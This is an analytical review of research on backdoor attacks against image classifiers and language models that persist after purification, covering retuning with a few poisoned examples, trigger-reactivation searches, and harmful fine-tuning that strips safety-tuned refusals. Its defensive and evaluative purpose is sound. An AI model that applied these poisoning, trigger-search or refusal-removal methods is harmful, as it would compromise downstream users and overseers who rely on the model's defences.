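# Attacks on AI models after they have been defended: when they are realistic and what defence research should assume

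## Who can reach a model after it has been defended

An attack on a defended machine-learning model is an attempt to undo or get around a safety measure already applied to it. The measure may be purification, which removes hidden malicious behaviour, or safety tuning, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have reversed both in the laboratory, sometimes with very little training. How much this matters to anyone who runs a model depends on who could do the same to it, and papers differ widely on this point. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that studies assume attackers have such different powers that the results easily stop being comparable.

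### Training, poisoning and repair

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, also called weights. Training is the search for good values. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, write its aim as

Θ* = arg min Σ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here F_Θ(xᵢ) is the network's output on the training input xᵢ, zᵢ is the correct answer, and L measures the distance between the two. Training on road signs, for example, means adjusting the weights using thousands of labelled photographs until the network names most signs correctly.

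Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works and continues the training on a smaller set of examples. For example, a network that recognises American road signs can learn to recognise Swedish ones. According to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), fine-tuning a model for image recognition takes a few hours on a single graphics processor, while training one from scratch takes weeks on many of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, requires even less computation. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, which its maker can share as a separate file. A law firm might train an adapter so that a general chatbot drafts letters in the house style.

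All of this depends on nobody having tampered with the training examples. Poisoning means putting chosen examples into the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Liu and colleagues reproduced a case in face recognition. They picked 180 people from the training set, superimposed a particular pair of sunglasses on their faces and relabelled the pictures with the name of one target person. The trained network recognised ordinary faces with 97.8% accuracy and identified every test face wearing the sunglasses as the target. Hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor, and the pattern that sets it off is the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants, here 100%. In *BadNets* the trigger was a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. For language models, Li and colleagues list triggers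 including single words, long text templates, topics and a switch of language.

Purification tries to remove a backdoor from a trained model. Liu and colleagues first tried pruning, in which they ran clean inputs through the suspect network, recorded how active each neuron was, and deleted the least active neurons one by one until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by about 4%. The idea is that a backdoor tends to use neurons that clean inputs leave idle. Pruning cut the success rate of the sunglasses attack to 0%, that of an attack on spoken digits from 77% to 13%, and that of the Post-it attack from 98% to 35%. They then built an attack that evades pruning by making clean and trigger-bearing inputs use the same neurons, and countered it by adding fine-tuning on clean data. Most purification methods since then have used pruning, fine-tuning or both, often after trying to reconstruct the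 trigger.

Safety tuning, unlike purification, trains a model to refuse harmful requests. A developer might show a language model requests for help with a poisoning, each paired with a refusal, until the model refuses such requests in general. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens or removes what the model learned this way. Safety tuning and harmful fine-tuning are mechanically the same operation on different data, which is a large part of why harmful fine-tuning is hard to defend against. Much of the backdoor literature also calls purification "safety tuning", but here the term means only training to refuse.

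### The order of events

The stages of a model's life are roughly data collection, training, defence, release, further training and use. Different organisations often handle different stages, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) points out for generative AI, where one company trains a general model on data from across the internet and others adapt it and build products on it. The defence can come before or after release. A laboratory normally safety-tunes a chatbot before releasing it, whereas purification is more often done by the recipient. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual case, in which a practitioner downloads a model from a public platform such as Hugging Face, purifies it as a precaution, and then fine-tunes it or puts it to use.

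The later a defender acts, the less they control. According to the survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), a defender who acts during training controls the whole procedure, one who acts after training has the finished model and perhaps a small clean dataset, and one who acts while the model is in use controls only the inputs. Purification happens after training. The person doing it does not know what the trigger looks like and usually lacks the resources to train a replacement from scratch.

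In the classic account of a backdoor attack, the attacker finishes work on the model before any defence begins. *BadNets* describes a user who wants a network and a trainer who supplies it. The user sends the design, the trainer returns the weights, and the user accepts them if accuracy on a private test set reaches an agreed level. A malicious trainer may do anything before the handover, including setting weights by hand, but afterwards can only give the network inputs that contain the trigger. Liu and colleagues kept this arrangement but let the user prune and fine-tune the network on receipt. Their pruning-aware attacker anticipates this defence but has to prepare for it before the handover, and cannot respond to what the defender actually did.

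Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, bring the attacker back. They lay out attack and defence in four stages:

| Stage | Who acts | What happens | Output when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Pre-training | Attacker | Adds the trigger and a false label to a small part of the dataset | No trained model yet |
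| II. Training | Attacker | Trains the backdoor into the model | The attacker's target |
| III. Post-training | Defender | Removes the backdoor's effect with the help of some clean samples | No longer the target |
| IV. Inference (use) | Attacker | Looks for an altered trigger that works on the purified model | The target again, if the search succeeds |

They remark that earlier attack papers concentrated on stages I and II and largely neglected stage III. Their own attacker returns only at stage IV, and can change the input but cannot reach the defended model. The table should also have rows for release and further training. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) notes that purified models often go on to customised fine-tuning. Anyone who can influence that training can attack the model again between stages III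 and IV.

### What a threat model has to state

A threat model sets out what a study assumes about the attacker. For attacks after a defence, it needs six parts. The goal is the behaviour the attacker wants from the model. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model, its training data and the defence. Access is whether the attacker can reach the model's inputs, training examples or weights. The budget is the data, training steps, money or queries available to the attacker. Timing is when the attacker acts relative to the defence, and the victim is whoever is harmed if the attack works.

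*BadNets* specifies all six. The attacker wants a network that passes the user's test but misreads signs with a sticker on them. They know the design and the training data but not the private test set, control the entire training run, and can poison any number of examples. They act before the handover, and the attack harms the customer who deploys the network and pedestrians crossing the road.

NIST classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has no separate headings for budget and victim, and research papers also tend to leave these two vague. Leaving out the budget can make an attack look easier than it is, or a defence look stronger. For example, Li and colleagues' BadEdit method writes a backdoor directly into a language model's weights with about 15 samples. It needs very little data but complete access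 to the weights, so a reader told only about the data could badly misjudge who could carry it out.

### Four positions

After the defence an attacker can stand in one of four places.

An ordinary user can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. NIST calls this query access, and considers attacks that need only this among the most practical because they use interfaces that exist for normal use. Zhu and colleagues (2026) give their attacker only query access, with no access to the training data, the purification procedure or the weights. The attacker may well be the person who planted the backdoor, and so already know the original trigger.

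A customer of a fine-tuning service can also upload training examples. The provider trains a private copy of its model on them and lets the customer query that copy, but keeps the weights. The provider can therefore inspect the data before training and test the copy afterwards.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so no provider controls access to them. The person who downloads the model can read and change any parameter, and can train the model for as long as they can afford to. NIST puts both the fine-tuning customer and the downloader under "model control", and adds that how a developer releases a model affects which attacks are possible. NIST's category is a little too broad, because only the fine-tuning customer has to go through a provider to change the weights.

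A supplier provides something that another person will train on or run: a dataset, a model, an adapter. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a supplier who replaces a model with a modified copy in the channel that distributes it to users. This could be, for instance, a malicious maintainer or an intruder with a stolen publishing account. The attacker can rewrite the whole file but sees none of the victim's queries or outputs afterwards. If the original model had been through safety tuning, the swap comes after the defence. Other suppliers need far less access. NIST mentions datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, where an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content of their pages.

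People move between these positions. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can change only their own copy. With everyone else's copies, they are still a user who can send inputs, though they know more about the model than most users. Zhu, Liang and Wu cover this case with a version of their attack in which the adversary can read the defended model's weights but not change them. A downloader or customer who publishes a model or adapter they have trained becomes a supplier.

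### Whose model, and who is harmed

Suppose a customer uses a fine-tuning service to strip the refusals from a private copy of a model and then asks that copy for help with a crime. The people harmed are outsiders, and the provider's other customers are unaffected because their model has not changed. NIST calls the attacker's goal misuse enablement, which means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. If a supplier poisons a dataset instead, the person who trains on it unintentionally ends up with a model that works against them or their users. NIST treats such cases as integrity violations, and also as supply-chain attacks when the harm comes through someone else's model or data.

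*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) similarly distinguishes malicious fine-tuning, where the trainer wants the harmful result, from data contamination, where an outsider plants examples that a developer later collects. It adds a third case, imperfect curation, which involves no attacker. For example, a company might fine-tune a model to edit news articles using its own archive, which happens to favour one political side on some issues.

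A defence can count on the trainer's help only when the trainer is the victim. A victim will screen the data, run a purification method, and report any problem they find. The attacker uses a trigger to stay hidden from the trainer, since a model that misbehaved all the time would fail the first accuracy check. When the trainer is the attacker and wants a model without refusals, they will not run a tool that puts refusals back, so the protection has to lie in the provider's checks or in the weights themselves.

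A victim who retrains a backdoored model may not remove the backdoor. In *BadNets*, a user took a backdoored network for American road signs and retrained it on Swedish ones, and the new network still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports a similar result for language models that act as agents. After a developer fine-tuned a backdoored public model on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate stayed above 90% on one benchmark of agent tasks and at 100% on another.

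### If the attacker can retrain the model, why would an old backdoor matter?

Much of the evidence that purification is shallow comes from the retuning attack, in which a researcher briefly trains a purified model on a few poisoned examples and checks whether the old backdoor returns. This requires being able to change the purified model's weights. Min and colleagues, who used the attack to test a range of purification methods, concede that this is "not practical in a real-world threat model" and then propose an attack that works through inputs alone.

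A sceptic could go further and argue that an attacker who can rewrite the weights of a model somebody else is running does not need to revive an old backdoor, because they could install a new one with a fresh trigger or replace the whole model. An attacker who can rewrite only a private copy gains even less, since nobody else uses that copy. On this view, the retuning attack assumes such a powerful attacker that its result does not matter.

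The objection holds for most readings of retuning as an attack. It is weaker when someone else retrains the model and the attacker only slips a few examples into the data, because a leftover backdoor might make those few examples more effective. Retuning can also serve as a test that involves no attacker, and Min and colleagues introduce it as something an "attacker or evaluator" might do. In 2018, Liu and colleagues had already argued that a paper presenting a defence should assume a strong attacker, which supports testing defences with retuning. They said a paper presenting an attack should instead assume a weak attacker, to show that even weak ones are dangerous.

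Both replies depend on the claim that a purified model picks up the backdoor more readily than a model that never had one. Experiments can check this by training both models on the same few poisoned examples and comparing the attack success rates.

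## Training a purified model on poisoned data again

Min and colleagues made this comparison for image classifiers. Most of their experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a common network for image recognition. They planted backdoors in four ways. BadNet puts a small checkerboard patch in the corner of a picture, Blended mixes faint noise into the whole picture, and SSBA hides a different pattern in each picture. LC (for label-consistent) leaves the poisoned pictures with their correct labels, so checking the labels would reveal nothing wrong. In all four, the attacker wants the network to put any picture containing the trigger into one chosen class.

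### The procedure

In the main setting, the attacker poisons 5% of the training set, or 2,500 pictures. The network trains for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and reaches an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 96%. A defender then purifies the network, and the ASR falls to a few per cent.

For the retuning attack, Min and colleagues then put together 1,000 pictures, a few of them poisoned and the rest clean pictures from the original training set, which keep the network accurate. They trained the purified network on this set for five epochs and measured the ASR again. The network processes 5,000 pictures during retuning, compared with five million in its original training.

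The paper describes the poisoned pictures as less than 1% of those used to plant the backdoor, which would mean fewer than 25. Its appendix lists only five for BadNet, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC. The single Blended picture passes through the network five times in the whole procedure. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the experiments used up to 35 poisoned pictures, which is 1.4% of 2,500 and exceeds the paper's own limit. This probably does not matter much, because a clean network retuned the same way stayed below 2% ASR there.

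They retuned networks purified by five published methods. Of these, ANP prunes the neurons that react most to small adversarial changes in the weights. I-BAU and FT-SAM fine-tune the network. BTI-DBF tries to reconstruct the trigger, then trains the network to ignore it.

The fifth method, FST, came from much the same team a year earlier. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data fails when the attacker poisoned only a small part of the training set. With 1% poisoned, the BadNet backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time after fine-tuning. They argued that at low poisoning rates the network represents clean and trigger-bearing pictures in overlapping ways, so small adjustments cannot separate them. FST therefore replaces the network's last layer with random weights and adds a penalty α⟨w,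 w_ori⟩ during fine-tuning, where w is the new last layer and w_ori is the old one. The inner product is large when the two point in the same direction, so the penalty pushes the new layer away from the old one, and the rest of the network has to adjust.

Min and colleagues also included two reference points, a clean network that never had a backdoor and a network repaired by exact purification. In exact purification, the defender knows the real trigger, adds it to 10% of the clean fine-tuning pictures, keeps the correct labels and trains for 20 epochs. No real defender knows the trigger, but this method roughly shows what a thorough repair can achieve.

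These are the results for ResNet-18 with 5% of the training set poisoned:

| Attack | Poisoned pictures among the 1,000 | Clean network, ASR after retuning | Exact purification, after | ANP, after | FST, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 5 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 1 | 8.1% | 4.9% | 54.9% | 99.9% |
| SSBA | 10 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| LC | 2 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 97.9% | 90.4% |

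Min and colleagues report an average recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST across all the datasets and networks in their main comparison. These figures match the average ASR after retuning. Subtracting the small ASR that each network had before retuning gives only slightly lower gains, of about 80 and 84 percentage points.

A few purified networks did resist retuning, which is not visible in the averages. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training set, retuning brought the Blended backdoor in the ANP network up to just 0.8%, less than the clean network reached. In ResNet-50, a larger network, the BadNet backdoor came back to 18% after I-BAU, compared with 4% for a clean network. The paper's statement that all the methods quickly lose their effect still holds for nearly every combination of method and attack.

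### Why the clean network matters

Any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. A purified network that reaches 100% ASR after retuning may have kept part of the old backdoor or learned a new one, and the ASR alone doesn't show which.

Even a few poisoned examples can begin to teach a clean network the backdoor, which makes it harder to tell apart from a purified one. Min and colleagues say they used so few because ten BadNet pictures instead of five would have significantly raised the clean network's attack success rate (ASR) too. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports a similar effect in a different experiment. When networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with only ten Blended pictures in the entire training set, the trigger worked on 11–16% of test pictures, compared with 2–3% for a network that had never seen it.

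So the informative quantity is a difference between two gains:

excess = (ASR of purified network after − before) − (ASR of clean network after − before)

Here is the calculation for the same ResNet-18 networks, averaged over the four attacks. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Network | ASR before | ASR after | Gain | Excess over the clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | – |
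| Exact purification | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 80.4 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 | 84.2 | 82.2 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.3 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 | 90.5 | 88.5 |

The subtraction changes little here because the number of poisoned pictures was chosen so that the clean network would learn almost nothing. With a few hundred poisoned pictures, both networks would probably reach 100%, and the excess would be zero whatever the purified one had retained. Because the excess depends on the number of pictures, it would be more useful to know how many each network needs to reach, say, 50% ASR.

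The clean network is also not quite the right control, because it has not been purified. Purification changes any network, including one with nothing to remove. Xu and colleagues measured this for a different purpose. They trained a "twin" of each backdoored network with the same recipe and random seed, but replaced the poisoned pictures with their originals. Where the software could not run without any poison, they left in at most ten poisoned pictures. They then applied the same defence to both networks. Seven of the eight defences reduced the twin's accuracy on clean pictures too, by between 0.13 and 5.7 points, and the eighth ruined it. An accuracy loss that papers attribute to removing a backdoor can therefore be partly an effect the defence would have on any network.

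The same might be true of how readily a network learns. FST, for example, discards the last layer, and a network with a recently rebuilt last layer may pick up any new association faster. A purified twin, retuned on the same poisoned pictures, would settle this:

excess = (ASR of purified backdoored network after − before) − (ASR of purified twin after − before)

Xu and colleagues used their twins to study accuracy and did not retune them. Another check would be to retune the purified network with a trigger it has never seen. If it learned the new trigger as fast as the old one, that would suggest the network is easy to poison in general, and a leftover backdoor would not be needed to explain the speed. Min and colleagues report neither check.

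The network from exact purification offers some reassurance, since it also went through 20 epochs of fine-tuning and did not become easier to poison. But the comparison is uneven, because this network was trained to give the correct label when the trigger is present, and retuning has to overcome that training. This may be why its ASR on Blended rose by 1.6 points while the clean network's rose by 7.2.

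An excess of 80 or 90 points is still hard to explain as a general readiness to learn, particularly for ANP, which only prunes neurons. Most of these networks probably retained much of the backdoor.

### How far a purified network has moved

Min and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights. Let W₀ be the weights of the backdoored network and W₁ those of the purified one. They mixed the two in varying proportions:

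W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁, with t between 0 and 1

If a weight is 2.0 in the backdoored network and 3.0 in the purified one, it is 2.5 at t = 0.5. Each value of t gives a complete network that they could test on pictures containing the trigger. They plotted the backdoor error, 1 − ASR, against t and called the result the backdoor-connected path. Researchers use this technique, known as linear mode connectivity, to check whether two trained networks lie in the same "basin", a region of weights across which the error stays roughly constant.

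The purified networks lay in a different basin from the backdoored network, W₀. They shared this basin with the exactly purified network, and mixing any of them with it did not bring the backdoor back. The methods differed in how soon the backdoor returned as the purified network was mixed with W₀. With exact purification, the ASR was 2% or less at the midpoint and stayed low until W₀ made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other methods, it had passed 20% by the time W₀ made up somewhat more than half. On this account, ordinary purification stops as soon as the ASR is low, at a point from which a little training can restore the backdoor.

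This fits the retuning results, but it leaves some room for doubt. Retuning moves the weights wherever the 1,000 pictures push them, not in a straight line back to W₀. The evidence also comes from only a few methods, and FST doesn't fit well. It was built to move the last layer away from its backdoored position, yet it relapsed more than ANP did. If distance protects a network, distance in the last layer alone is evidently not enough.

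### Path-Aware Minimization

A better test of the explanation is to push a network further along the path and see whether it relapses less. Min and colleagues' own defence, Path-Aware Minimization or PAM, does this. It needs a set of clean pictures and a second set onto which the defender has placed a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with their correct labels. The objective is

min over W of E[ L( f(W + ρ·W_d/‖W_d‖; x), y ) ], where W_d = W₀ − W

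L is the usual training loss, x a picture and y its correct label. W_d points from the current weights back towards the backdoored network, and ρ sets the length of the step in that direction. Training starts from the backdoored network and repeats two operations:

W̃ᵢ = Wᵢ + ρ·(W₀ − Wᵢ)/‖W₀ − Wᵢ‖

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ − η·∇L(W̃ᵢ)

Each PAM update has two steps. The first moves temporarily back towards the backdoored network, to a point W̃ᵢ where the backdoor is more active. The second calculates the weight change that would correct the errors at W̃ᵢ and applies it to the current weights Wᵢ, with learning rate η. An ordinary method stops learning about the backdoor once the attack success rate (ASR) at Wᵢ is near zero, because no errors remain to correct. There are still errors at W̃ᵢ, so PAM keeps moving the weights away from the backdoored network.

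PAM works well against the retuning attack. On the networks in the table above, the average ASR after retuning is 4.55%, 0.3 points higher than for the clean network. BTI-DBF, which uses the same reconstructed triggers, ended at 92%. Min and colleagues also combined BTI-DBF with sharpness-aware minimisation, a general technique that resembles PAM but steps in whichever direction raises the loss most. With that combination, ASR returned to at least 92% on every attack, which suggests that PAM works because of the direction of its step.

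Their summary says that the average ASR after retuning is "lower than 4.5%" across all three datasets. In the tables, four of the six averages are above that limit, although the mean of all six, 4.37%, is below it. The four CIFAR-10 settings average 4.55%, 3.73%, 4.97% and 4.52%, CIFAR-100 averages 0.95%, and Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, averages 7.48%. Some individual attacks go higher, and SSBA returns to 14% on Tiny-ImageNet and on ResNet-50. All of these are still far below the 77% average that FST reached on Tiny-ImageNet.

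The loss of accuracy also varies by dataset. The paper reports a loss of around 2%, which is right for CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet accuracy on clean pictures drops from 73.1% to 68.2%.

A defender would also have to choose ρ. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for BadNet and LC, but a real defender does not know which attack they face. Min and colleagues recommend raising ρ as long as clean accuracy stays above a threshold, such as 92%. In their test on Blended, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced the ASR after retuning from 33% to 10%, and raising it to 0.5 reduced the ASR to 2.7%.

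All of these results are for retuning with between one and 35 poisoned pictures. PAM clearly makes a network harder to re-poison with that many, but the results do not show that the backdoor has been permanently removed.

### Vision-language models

In October 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues reported a similar test on models that reply in text to an image and a text prompt, in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They backdoored the models to reply "you have been hacked lol" when the image contained the trigger. Their main target was LLaVA-1.5-7B, and they trained only its adapter, here a small network that passes information from the image encoder to the language model.

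Their method, OrthoPurify, makes use of the fact that the adapter's original weights are public. Subtracting these from the backdoored weights gives the update ΔW, which contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, both the task and the backdoor. The defender also fine-tunes the original adapter for a few steps on 64 clean examples, to see what an honest update looks like. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into separate directions ordered by importance, then yields the ten main directions of each update. Most of the backdoored directions lie within 30 degrees of the honest ones, and a few are almost at right angles to them. The defender treats those more than 50 degrees away as carrying the backdoor and removes them:

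W_purified = W_backdoored − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

The columns of D are the suspicious directions. The defence reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all the main experiments, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks.

To test whether the backdoor would return, Yang and colleagues further trained the purified LLaVA models on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. The comparison models regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while the ASR of the OrthoPurify models rose much more slowly. They conclude that pruning only suppresses a backdoor, while OrthoPurify forces the attacker to build a new one.

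The result is encouraging, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the model treated with fine-pruning is the only real baseline. The other two are a model with no defence and one treated with CLP, another pruning method. CLP had left the ASR above 50% on both attacks tested, so it had never removed the backdoor.

The comparison also lacks a clean model as a control. Yang and colleagues could have included one, because they had trained clean models to check that OrthoPurify does not harm a model without a backdoor. Without it, the results show that OrthoPurify's curve is lower than fine-pruning's, but not whether it is as low as a clean model's.

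The doses of poisoned data are also much larger than in the experiments on image classifiers. The original attack used about 300 poisoned examples, 10% of a fine-tuning set of 3,000. A dose of 50 is a sixth of that, and 500 is more than the original dose. Retraining on that many examples shows little more than that a model can be backdoored twice.

For the BadNet attack, the directions that OrthoPurify removes account for only 3.4% of the update, measured by its squared size. The purified adapter stays close to the backdoored one but still resists re-poisoning better than one that has been pruned and fine-tuned. If this result holds up, it complicates the idea that a purified model is safe because it has moved far from the backdoored one. Which directions a defence changes may matter more than how far it moves the model. PAM's success would be compatible with this, since PAM corrects the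 errors it finds on the way back to the backdoored network.

### Language models

The question is more pressing for language models because some recent methods deliberately change as little as possible. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes one that edits a model's weights so that it can no longer write along a single internal direction associated with the backdoor, without changing the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. The defender has to know the trigger. Averaged over six attacks on two small models, the edit reduced the ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5% on Qwen3-4B. On ordinary prompts, the edited models behaved almost exactly as before, and their behaviour changed much less than that of models repaired by fine-tuning.

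Kim and colleagues judge the repair by attack success rate (ASR), general ability, safety and how much ordinary behaviour changes, without training the edited model again. Min and colleagues' account suggests that such a light edit should be easy to reverse, though OrthoPurify's result suggests it might hold. Retuning the edited models alongside clean ones would test this and take little compute.

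Kim and colleagues compare against a method that is close to exact purification. It inserts the known trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give its normal answers. This removed backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse to help, but it left an ASR of 84% or more on both models when the backdoor inserted a secret key into computer code. The training prompts were general instructions, so the model may never have learned to ignore the trigger when writing code. Exact purification was robust on image classifiers, but knowing the trigger does not guarantee a good repair in a system that does many things.

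The closest equivalent to a retuning test for language models comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular knowledge. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes experiments in which a model was trained to stop producing certain keywords, then briefly trained on related text that did not contain them. The model began to produce the keywords again. It must have kept them, since the second round of training did not contain them. This experiment therefore needs no clean control, unlike a retuning test, where the model could learn the association being tested for from the poisoned examples.

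The experiments also found that keywords were harder to recover the further unlearning had moved the model from its original state, which supports the idea that distance helps the defence, at least for knowledge. More training did not always recover more keywords, and on one dataset recovery declined after about 40 steps.

A low ASR can be misleading even when nobody retrains the model. Backdoors are commonly removed with gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse at producing the attacker's target when the trigger is present. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, point out that in a classifier this lowers the target class's score and raises the scores of all the others. The trigger may then send inputs to a different wrong class. For example, a news article with the trigger that was once classified as "sports"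 might now be classified as "business". The usual ASR counts only "sports", so it falls even though the trigger still causes errors. Checking whether the model gives the correct answer when the trigger is present would catch this and takes almost no extra work.

### Test or attack

Min and colleagues reasonably concede that retuning is impractical as a real attack, but how much this weakens the results depends on what those results are meant to show.

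Retuning tests whether a purification method returns a network to the condition of one that never had a backdoor. The large excess over the clean network is good evidence that, for most of the methods and attacks tried, it does not. This is a reason to distrust the claim that a method "removes" backdoors when the only evidence is a low ASR.

The residue in a purified model does not necessarily endanger the model in use, because it may never matter in practice. Passing the test also proves less than failing it. If a network's attack success rate stays at 4% after training on five poisoned pictures, the result shows only that the network can resist that many.

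The test also cannot help the person who most needs reassurance, someone who has downloaded a suspicious model and purified it. That person does not know the trigger and so has no poisoned examples to retune the model with. Researchers can run the test on backdoors they planted themselves, but practitioners have to hope that the results carry over to their own models.

Retuning is a plausible attack mainly when the model's owner unknowingly trains on a few poisoned examples. In that case, the final attack success rate and the effort the old backdoor saves the attacker matter more than how far that rate exceeds a clean model's.

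Reviving an old backdoor could take only slightly fewer poisoned pictures than planting a new one. Five BadNet pictures among 1,000 revived the old backdoor completely, and Min and colleagues' remark about ten pictures suggests that a network without any backdoor would not need many more. An attacker who can slip in five pictures can often slip in twenty, and could then choose a new trigger. The old backdoor would be more useful where the owner screens the data and every extra poisoned example adds to the risk of discovery. With Blended, a single picture raised the attack success rate to 99.9% on the FST network and 8% on the clean one.

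Min and colleagues also ran the retuning themselves, choosing the learning rate and the number of epochs and filling the rest of the set with pictures from the original training data. An owner who fine-tunes a purified model would make their own choices and would often be training it for a different task. The averages of 82% and 85% are therefore not estimates of how often such an attack would succeed. To estimate that, researchers would have to add a handful of poisoned examples to an owner's data, let the owner fine-tune as they normally would, and do the same with a clean model.

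## Reviving a backdoor without changing the model

An attacker who planted a backdoor still knows the trigger after a defender has purified the model. They may be able to alter the trigger until it works again, which would require sending inputs to the model but no access to its training. For example, someone who taught a face-recognition network to respond to a pair of sunglasses could add faint noise to photographs of people wearing them, and look for noise that brings back the old response. This possibility is the main reply to the objection that retuning the model is impractical.

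A reactivation attack revives a backdoor without changing the model's weights. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) and Yang and colleagues' work on OrthoPurify instead use "reactivation" to mean retraining on poisoned examples, which this report calls retuning.

### Measuring a dormant backdoor

Zhu, Liang and Wu first asked whether a purified network still processes the trigger as it did before purification. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares a backdoored network (A), the same network after a defence (D) and a clean network (C).

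At each layer, they select the neurons in A that respond most strongly to the trigger. They then run trigger-bearing pictures through all three networks and record what these neurons do. To compare the recordings they use centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity score that is 1 for identical recordings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Finally, they rescale the scores and average them over the N layers:

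BEC = (1/N) Σₗ (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

At layer l, S_DA is the similarity between the defended and backdoored networks, and S_CA is the similarity between the clean and backdoored networks. S_AA compares the backdoored network with itself, so it is always 1. If S_CA is 0.4 and S_DA is 0.85, the layer contributes (0.85 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.75. A coefficient of 0 means the defended network resembles the backdoored one no more than a clean network does, and 1 means the relevant neurons behave just as they did before the defence.

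The coefficient stayed high in many purified networks whose attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero. It was highest after FST, which rebuilds the last layer, and lower after I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU (which trains the network on adversarially altered images). Zhu, Liang and Wu conclude that the backdoors are dormant.

The similarity may also arise partly because the defended network was derived from the backdoored one, while the clean network was trained separately. A short round of fine-tuning leaves much of a network's activity unchanged, whether or not that activity is related to the backdoor. Computing the same coefficient for neurons that do not respond to the trigger would show how much of the similarity has this cause.

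### Searching for an altered trigger

A dormant backdoor matters more if somebody can use it. Zhu, Liang and Wu therefore searched for a small change Δ to the original trigger ξ that would make the defended network choose the attacker's target class t:

min over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ of Σ [ L(f(x_{ξ+Δ}), t) − λ·log(1 − max_{k≠t} p_k) ]

Here x_{ξ+Δ} is a picture with the altered trigger, and p_k is the probability that the network assigns to class k. The first term rewards the target class, and the second penalises any other class that keeps a high probability. In the main experiments, ρ limits the change in each pixel to 5% of the brightness range. The same Δ must work for all pictures, so an attacker who finds it can reuse it.

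They tried this under three assumptions about access:

- In the white-box setting, the attacker can read the defended network's weights but not change them, and follows the gradient to a good Δ.
- In the query-only setting, the attacker sends pictures and receives the network's score for every class. A random search proposes changes to Δ and keeps those that help.
- In the transfer setting, the attacker applies several defences to a backdoored network of their own, finds a Δ that works on the results, and tries it on a network that somebody else has purified by another method.

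The query-only attacker may use up to 10,000 queries per picture, or up to ten million for the full set of 1,000 pictures containing the trigger. The attack worked about as well with fewer pictures, so a real attacker might need far fewer queries.

These attack success rates are averages over seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. NC reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. NAD fine-tunes the network, guided by a second copy that has already been fine-tuned.

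| Defence | Original trigger | Altered trigger, white-box | Altered trigger, query-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

Across all six defences, altering the trigger raised the ASR by an average of 77 points in the white-box setting and 43 points in the query-only setting. These averages include networks that were still fully backdoored, because NC had no effect on four of the seven attacks. For the four defences that had brought the average ASR below 7%, the query-only gain was about 55 points.

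The coefficient does not predict the query-only results well. FST left the highest coefficient, but the query-only attack did better against FT-SAM, which left a lower one. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that FST's new last layer cuts the connection between the leftover backdoor and the output. They do find a strong correlation between the coefficient and white-box success for most attacks.

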